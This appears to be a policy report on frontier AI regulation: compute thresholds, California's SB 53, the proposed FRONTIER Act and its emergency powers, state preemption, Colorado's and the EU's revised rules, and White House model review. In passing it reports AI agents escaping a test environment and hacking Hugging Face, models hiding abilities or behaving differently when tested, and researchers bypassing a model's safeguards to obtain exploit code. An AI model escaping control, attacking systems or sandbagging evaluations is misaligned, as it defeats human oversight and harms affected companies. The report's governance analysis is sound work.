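| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o. A limit on pretraining loss, which OpenAI had proposed the month before, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from improvements made after pretraining. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

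SB 53 counts the computation used for reinforcement learning, so companies cannot escape the law just by moving work to that later stage of training. But a single total counts all operations equally, even though an operation in one kind of training can add much more capability than an operation in another.

None of the three thresholds counts the computation a model uses after training, when it answers questions. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and often do better with more time. A customer can also pay for 100 attempts at a hard problem and keep the best one. Both methods improve results without changing the training total, so a model below a threshold can outperform one above it if it uses enough computation to answer.

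A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. This gives the small model some of the large one's abilities with much less computation. New York's original bill would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation used to distill it cost more than $5 million.

### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and an earlier bill, SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

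McCandlish blamed the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for excluding the incident. SB 53's definition of an incident may also have excluded it, because the definition covers a loss of control over a frontier model only if someone dies or is injured, and the attack was on computer systems. Lowering the compute threshold would not change that definition. The November recommendations would require companies to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, and would shorten the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two, according to Wiblin.

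The attorney general is suing OpenAI under other laws over the attack. But SB 53 was meant to give officials early evidence of dangerous behaviour, and its definitions did not cover this attack, the first prominent case.

### When ordinary models cross the threshold

A compute threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more, models that are no longer among the most advanced may use more than 10²⁶ operations. An analysis cited by JD Supra projected about 30 models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Such projections depend on assumptions about how much computation companies use, so they may be too high if other developers have become as efficient as Anthropic.

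California's revenue test reduces the burden on start-ups that cross the compute threshold. They have to publish reports on their models, but do not have to maintain a full safety framework until their revenue passes $500 million. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has no revenue test, so it is more exposed to this problem. The Commission can accept a developer's argument that a model poses no systemic risk, but it has to consider each case separately.

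The two errors require opposite corrections. A threshold meant to cover only the few most advanced models should rise as developers use more computation, while one meant to cover every model that could help someone build a biological weapon should fall as developers need less computation to make such a model. SB 53 targets frontier models but justifies its duties by the harm those models could do, so its threshold has to serve both purposes.

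For the second purpose, the threshold may not need to fall as fast as efficiency improves, because society can adapt to a capability once it is familiar. For instance, software companies can use AI to repair flaws before attackers find them. Defences against biological weapons are harder to improve quickly, so a threshold that is safe for one risk may be too high for another.

### Regulating companies instead of models

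In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should apply to the companies developing the most advanced AI, whatever the size of any one model. They suggested identifying those companies by their yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as a possible threshold.

One reason is that total spending covers reinforcement learning, experiments and methods not yet invented. A company can train a leading model with surprisingly little computation, but learning how usually takes expensive research. Even if most of Anthropic's models are below 10²⁶ operations, a spending test would still cover the company and everything it builds.

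Many risks also come from how a company behaves. It might fail to protect its models from theft, or use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Rules about security, whistleblowers and internal use are easier to apply to an organisation than to a list of models, and SB 53's framework requirement already imposes some such rules on large developers.

A spending test would miss a small company that copied a dangerous capability. If the sixfold estimate holds, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost $4 million in two years, which a company spending far less than $1 billion could afford. Supporters can answer that the largest companies will usually reach a new capability first, which gives governments time to learn about it before smaller companies follow. But that time may be short, and a rule that applies only to large companies would still not cover the smaller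 ones.

Companies could also use creative accounting to stay under a spending threshold, because a company that sells advertising, cloud services and AI has to decide which engineers and computers belong to AI research. Revenue is easier to check but is a weaker indicator of what a company is building. A revenue test would have missed the start-up Safe Superintelligence, which raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A fixed dollar amount also loses value with inflation, as the Price-Anderson liability cap did. SB 53 does not index its $500 million threshold, so inflation would gradually bring smaller companies under the law.

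The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists tests based on valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and number of employees alongside one of 10²⁶ operations, which a new commission could adjust. A company could meet several of these tests at once. A longer list is harder to evade, but each item is another fixed term that someone has to keep up to date.

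California's November recommendations include a possible cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The amount allowed would grow with the company's total computing power, so the cap would not become outdated in the way that the fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations has. Companies could still try to label AI research as other work, and Wiblin warns that the law would need a definition of AI research that prevents this.

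### Testing capabilities and designating models

Capability tests most directly measure what legislators care about. A law could apply to any model that finds serious software flaws or gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, regardless of how its developer trained it. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed initiative that would apply only to companies with AI systems above a capability threshold set by a new commission.

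If test scores determined which models a law covered, a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model, when employees might already be using it. Tests also become outdated as models learn to pass them, and developers can train a model to pass a test without giving it the wider ability the test is supposed to measure. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. An official who sees a low score therefore has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or has not shown it.

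Kaplan favours combining several measures, including capability scores, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors who work inside the company. This would be more informative than one number but harder to write into a statute. Companies and regulators would also have more to argue about when the measures gave conflicting results.

In the EU, the Commission can designate individual models that the computing-power threshold misses. It can consider a model's test results, its number of users and the kinds of data it handles, without waiting for a new law. But it needs experts who can assess the evidence quickly, because developers replace their models within months. Developers also find it harder to plan when they don't know whether the Commission will designate their models. The Commission therefore has reasons to rely on the threshold in ordinary cases, even though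 designation would be most useful for capable models like the ones Anthropic trained with less computation than outsiders expected.

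## The FRONTIER Act: a proposed federal bargain for frontier AI

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would put the threshold of 10²⁶ operations into federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require AI developers to publish reports on their most powerful models, hire auditors, report dangerous incidents and obey emergency orders. In return, it would bar states from setting their own rules on most of the same matters.

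Congress has not passed the bill, and Trahan is already rewriting it. The July text would stop states from correcting an outdated federal threshold and would let federal officials correct it in only one direction.

### What each side would give

The bill has three tiers of developer. Each tier has its own duties and also carries those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
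|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model, report serious incidents within 72 hours, obey emergency orders |
| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department |
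| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules. Breaking the reporting or audit rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day for each violation.

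The spending tests partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies according to their research budgets. But spending counts only after a company has crossed the compute threshold. A developer that had spent $20 billion without starting to train a model above 10²⁶ operations would have no obligations under the Act. A start-up with enormous spending and almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require high revenue as well as high spending.

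Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. California's SB 53 does not require this. An escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack would qualify if the model had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Developers would gain a single national set of rules on these subjects and limits on when the federal government could stop a model. They would not get a liability cap like the one the Price-Anderson Act gives reactor owners. States could no longer write their own rules on these subjects, but their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue for penalties under the national rules.

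### A licence for verifiers, not for developers

A licensing regime forbids an activity unless officials have first given permission. The bill would create one only for the independent verification organisations that assess very large developers. An applicant would have to prove that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

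Large developers would have to register before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, by filing a statement of their ownership and contact details and paying a fee. Registration resembles a licence, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete statement because a model is unsafe. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion in three years.

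A verifier could not block a release either. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order. A developer could therefore release a model unless the government intervened. Under a licensing regime, any delay in government approval would hold up the release.

Some members of Congress want to license AI development itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, published in October. It would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to obtain a charter from Congress, while smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need federal approval before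 release.

Renewal would give Congress regular chances to change a company's terms, though ten years is a long wait in this industry. The $1 billion threshold would also be fixed. Charters could also give companies the kind of protected position that gas and electricity companies once had, and so a reason to defend the system against newcomers. The framework does not define "AI company", and Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill.

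The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is closer to a licence for individual models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations first, but could release the model without waiting if the government missed its deadline. Forbearance petitions under the Telecommunications Act have a similar rule for missed deadlines.

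Two other proposals stop short of a general licence. Senator Mark Warner's July package would create the first federal requirement for access to frontier models before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block dangerous models, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws.

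### A threshold that officials can only raise

Section 3(f) of the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Yet it also requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account inflation, the cost of training, and advances in algorithms and hardware.

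Some of these changes would call for a higher threshold and others for a lower one.

| What changes | Threshold affected | Correction needed | Could the Under Secretary make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation brings in smaller companies | Revenue and spending | Raise | Yes |
| Better defences make models just above the line harmless | Computation | Raise | Yes |
| Better algorithms make models below the line dangerous | Computation | Lower | No |
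| Cheaper development lets companies build dangerous models for less than $1 billion | Spending | Lower | No |

Suppose the Under Secretary found that models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations had become capable enough to present catastrophic risk. The threshold would then be too high under the criterion in section 3(f), but it would stay at 10²⁶ operations until Congress passed another law.

The official's duty to set the threshold at the best level is weak support for a power to lower it. The clause granting the power to change the threshold mentions only increases, and the review that the official must hold every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* also describes the power as one to increase the thresholds. Since *Loper Bright*, courts would decide the question without deferring to the official's interpretation.

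If training keeps becoming about six times more efficient each year, the threshold could be badly outdated before the first review, which might come two years after the law passes.

A one-way clause protects developers from officials who might widen the law after companies have invested. This is a reasonable answer to the hold-up problem, but that problem does not justify a clause as strict as the bill's. Lowering the compute threshold would expose a small company mainly to reporting duties and emergency orders, because the audit and framework requirements would still apply only to companies that had spent $1 billion. Congress could also have allowed reductions down to a stated minimum, such as the EU's 10²⁵.

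It is unclear whether a later Under Secretary could undo an increase, since returning to the old number would mean lowering the threshold. The Under Secretary would also be easy to replace. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Secretary of Commerce would fill the post without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. An administration that wanted less regulation could therefore raise the threshold fairly easily, after public comment and a delay of at least 180 days, and its successor might need Congress to lower it again.

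### Which duties would still reach a cheaper model

A company that has trained one model above the compute threshold remains a frontier developer, because the definition has no end date. But many of the company's duties apply only to frontier models. For example, a very large developer might have an older model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a newer, more capable one trained on 6 × 10²⁵.

| Duty | Older model | Newer model |
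|---|---|---|
| Public report before release | Yes | No |
| Coverage by the safety framework | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | No |
| Emergency orders | Yes | Only if the developer made it from a model already under an order |

Registration, the yearly audit and the verifier's assessment would apply to the company, so they would continue even if it used less computation for its latest model. An auditor would examine the company's internal controls, and a verifier would examine its governance and risk monitoring. They could find weak security or poor management even if it mainly affected the newer model.

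These duties would still give only partial protection. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework, which need not cover the newer model. The verifier assesses how well the company controls catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as risk arising from a frontier model, so a developer could argue that the newer model was outside the assessment.

This problem already exists, since the bill would not have required a public report on most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. A company that trained all its models below the threshold would have no duties under the bill, however much it spent.

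The emergency power is better designed in one respect. An order against a frontier model would normally also cover a later model if someone bound by the order trained it largely on the first model's outputs, however little computation they used. This would prevent a developer from escaping the order by distilling the banned model into a smaller one.

### Rules that could change without Congress

The Under Secretary would have much more freedom to update what covered companies must do. They would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the law's passage, review them at least once a year and revise them where necessary. If a new kind of danger appeared, such as a model learning to hide its abilities during tests, the Under Secretary could require companies to address it.

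An applicant for a verifier's licence would have to explain how its methods would keep pace with changes in AI development. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. If new capabilities showed that an earlier favourable assessment was no longer valid, the verifier would have to report this within seven days.

The bill also relies on a verifier's judgment rather than a numerical safety standard. The verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test can apply to technology that nobody has invented yet, but two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model, and the test could allow more risk from a more useful model.

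The bill's effect depends heavily on whether officials use these powers. A very large developer would have up to a year to hire a verifier, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take another client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and issued such a licence the same day, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after the law passed. If the Under Secretary never issued a licence, the duty would never begin, because the bill provides no other way to trigger it.

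A shortage of verifiers could also make it difficult to revoke a licence. Few organisations may have the necessary expertise and independence, and if only two held licences, revoking one would leave every very large developer with the same verifier. The bill requires Congress's investigative agency to report on the market every year, so legislators would at least learn about a shortage.

These clauses could keep the duties up to date for companies and models the law already covers, but they could not extend the law to a model below the threshold. The universal service charge on telephone bills had a similar weakness, because its rate could be adjusted but its base was shrinking.

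### One emergency power

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk would be catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would have to involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

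The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. The 90-day limit makes an order unlikely to outlast the danger that justified it. It also puts pressure on the government, which would have to keep justifying the order while the developer waited.

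Developers could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, the Commerce Department would instead have to go to court first and ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Section 8 would also prohibit every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. This would protect developers from conflicting orders, and would also let the Secretary of Commerce block such restrictions by refusing to act.

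The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The department would only have to consult the Secretary of Commerce. If Congress wanted both powers, it would have to write an exception to section 8.

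Despite the exclusive power, federal officials could still use existing laws against a frontier model on other grounds, such as a breach of export controls, or against a model below the threshold. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that the White House already controls model releases through the equivalent of a licensing regime, without authority from Congress. Section 8 would let a developer challenge such control in court if it rested largely on imminent catastrophic risk.

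The $1 billion damage figure is also fixed. The Under Secretary could not adjust it, so inflation would gradually lower the threshold for an emergency order in real terms.

### Preemption without an expiry date

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress has considered several versions of it for AI, and the scope and duration have changed each time.

| Date | Proposal | State rules it would block | Duration |
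|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | AI laws in general | 10 years |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Laws on AI model development | 3 years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No expiry date |
| November 2026 | Trahan's revision | Laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not yet released |

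The Senate removed the ten-year moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page draft that also covered subjects such as workforce training. The draft limited preemption to three years and set a similar limit on the powers of a federal AI centre, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call.

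In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states still signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed it, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

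The July bill would block fewer kinds of state law, but permanently. States would remain free to protect children, regulate the people and companies that use AI, apply general laws and set rules for their own purchases. In their summary, the bill's sponsors named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as the laws they wanted to displace.

If preemption expired after three years while the federal duties continued, companies would have to ask Congress to renew their protection, and legislators could demand a lower compute threshold in return. Price-Anderson's expiry dates gave critics of the nuclear industry a similar opportunity. Under the July bill, companies would keep their protection even if Congress did nothing, so they would have no reason to accept a correction they opposed.

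Preemption would also cover more models than the federal duties. The bill would block state rules about incidents involving "an AI model", not only frontier models. A state therefore could not require a developer to report an escape by a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and federal law would not require a report either, because the model is below the federal threshold. Each increase in that threshold would put more models in this gap.

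The gap may be narrower for disclosure and audits. The bill blocks state rules on those subjects mainly where they concern catastrophic risk, which it defines in terms of frontier models. A state could argue that it can still require safety reports on smaller models. Companies could reply that section 9 repeatedly refers to AI models in general, and a court would have to decide.

The bill's timing also creates a gap, because preemption has no delayed start date but large developers would have at least a year before they needed a federal safety framework or audit. Companies could stop following California's framework rules before the federal ones began. One of the bill's supporters, quoted in a release archived by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

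### Supporters and critics of the July bill

The sponsors argued that a uniform standard was better than 50 sets of state rules. Cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, warned in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that time to get AI policy right was running out. The consumer group Public Knowledge backed the bill after the sponsors narrowed its preemption clause, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

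Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, gave the Act a mixed response. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group objected that the Act would displace state safeguards and would give whistleblowers no way to report violations.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the June draft's whistleblower protections were its best provision and that the July bill dropped them. Employees could send the Under Secretary incident reports, as any member of the public could, but the bill would not stop their employers from firing them for it. This would make drift harder to detect, because employees are often the first to know that a model below the threshold has dangerous abilities.

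The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, wants audits for every frontier developer, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The July bill would require audits only for developers in the two higher tiers.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants national rules that companies can follow in every state. Its president, Matt Schruers, told the panel Keith covered that conflicting requirements were especially costly for small businesses and could drive some services out of a state. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

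CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an effect that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is also poor evidence for this bill, which would preempt only a few kinds of state law. The argument about small businesses is also weak, since California's and New York's frontier laws already exempt most of them.

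Utah is a clearer example of what states would lose. Fiefia proposed a law there with the same 10²⁶ threshold that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, and he plans to reintroduce it. The July bill would block its main provisions, though Utah could still enforce its rules for protecting children.

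### Floor preemption and the new Congress

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would use floor preemption, meaning that federal law would set a minimum, override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

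If federal law set only a floor, a federal threshold that officials cannot lower would be much less dangerous. California could lower its own threshold to 10²⁵ and enforce it, even if Congress left the national one at 10²⁶. Congress could also learn from the results before changing federal law.

But a floor would give companies much less in return for their federal duties, because they would still have to follow stricter rules in some states. Courts would also have to decide which laws were stricter. Suppose federal law gave every frontier developer 72 hours to report an incident, while a state gave 48 hours but applied its rule only to companies with $500 million in revenue. The state law would set a stricter deadline but cover fewer companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether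 a state law was more protective.

EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested that Congress reduce such conflicts by matching the strongest state protections in federal law. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts would deal only with direct contradictions between state and federal rules. This would work best when the law was new, but states would probably move ahead again as the technology changed.

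The July bill has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. The Associated Press reports that Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, though some Republicans may support new AI rules.

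Trahan's revision also competes with another bipartisan safety bill, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on the day she released hers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the start of December, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. Floor preemption could make other Republican votes harder to win, since a uniform national standard was one of the July bill's main attractions.

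## AI rules reopened or left unfixed: Colorado, the EU's delays and White House review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to obey it. The European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act six days before that part was due to take effect. The White House has been reviewing powerful models under arrangements it can change without asking Congress. These cases suggest that rules may change so easily that nobody can rely on them, which is the opposite danger from lock-in.

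### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 Act covered "high-risk" AI systems, which the law firm Alston & Bird describes as those that made, or were a substantial factor in, an important decision about someone in areas such as employment, education, lending, health care, housing and insurance. Companies would have had a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Mondaq reports that they would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess their systems' impact every year.

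Governor Jared Polis signed the Act despite doubts and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. They spent two years and three legislative sessions trying, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). Meanwhile, they postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

Pressure also came from outside the legislature. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, describes heavy criticism from industry and an executive order from President Trump that challenged state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The state's attorney general said he would not enforce the Act that summer while its replacement was pending.

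Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The lawsuit probably hurried the legislature, but Polis had wanted changes for two years before the court acted.

The new law removes the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk management programmes and the yearly assessments, and focuses on individual decisions instead. For example, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants must tell them before using it and keep records for three years. Applicants also have the right to an explanation, to correct errors and to a meaningful human review, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

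These rights help an applicant whom the software rejected because of a mistake in their file. They are less useful against software that gives lower scores to everyone from one group, because a single applicant cannot see the pattern. A yearly assessment of the whole system might have revealed it.

The new law is stricter in some ways. Alston & Bird notes that it has no exemption for small businesses that use the software. It also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology, according to Mondaq.

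Colorado avoided lock-in partly because its 2024 Act had not yet taken effect. Nobody was earning money from it or depending on its protection, so few people had a stake in defending it. The start date also put pressure on legislators, much as the Price-Anderson Act's expiry dates did on Congress. New York likewise amended its RAISE Act before it applied to anyone. But these early changes are weak evidence about what will happen to AI laws after companies have built their business around them. They also don't show whether Colorado's original duties would have worked, because the 2024 Act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

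### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act has its own category of high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone products, such as software for hiring, credit scoring or identifying people by their faces. Others are parts of products that must already meet EU safety rules. The main duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The Act sets general requirements and relies on technical standards to turn them into working procedures, but those standards were late. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies were worried about the August date because they lacked enough standards and guidance to follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason for the delay. The EU also wanted to simplify the Act and reduce the burden on companies (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

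The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and national governments approved it on 29 June, according to Secure Privacy (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

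| Type of high-risk system | New starting date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The EU took about eight months to change a fixed date in a statute, while Britain's Parliament took six years to lengthen the purchase period in its 1882 electricity law. The amendments that postponed the EU's date also banned more uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which had already begun.

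It is sensible to delay the rules until standards are ready, because companies that guess what the law requires may spend money on the wrong precautions. But people rejected by software for a job or a loan will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The delay also favoured companies that had done little to prepare over those that had paid to comply early. If companies expect another postponement in 2027, more of them will put off preparing, and the EU will find it harder to enforce the new date.

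The Commission's original proposal might have handled this better. It would have tied the starting date to the availability of standards, according to Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but give companies the full delay even if the standards arrive early. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce duties that companies do not know how to meet or pass another amendment.

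### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but called it off at the last moment. He said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The privacy association IAPP reports that the earlier draft asked developers to submit models for government review 90 days ahead, and that the final order cut this to 30.

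If a model stays competitive for 180 days, a 90-day wait could use up half that time and a 30-day wait a sixth, unless the developer would have spent those days on its own tests anyway.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review process. The agencies had to develop a classified set of tests to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and can help officials choose those partners.

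Developers do not have to take part. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

Unlike a compute threshold, the benchmark could catch a model that is good at hacking but took little computation to train, and the NSA can change the passing mark without a new law. But developers cannot check the result, and officials need only share it "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) notes that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining of a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

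The process could also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Because the benchmark measures cyber capabilities, a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon might not be covered.

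### Export controls on two Claude models

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners that used it to defend computer systems. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse.

Three days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

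The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws when the company tested them, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it.

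The legal basis for the ban was uncertain too. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and has often done this with semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security. The Harvard Law Review found it odd that the department justified a ban on nearly all foreigners by citing a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

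The letter had no end date, and its terms applied until the department sent another, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The table compares the letter with the emergency orders proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

| | June 2026 letter | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Took effect at once | A warning and time to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent |
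| Explanation | No specific details | Written finding needed for a final order |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one |

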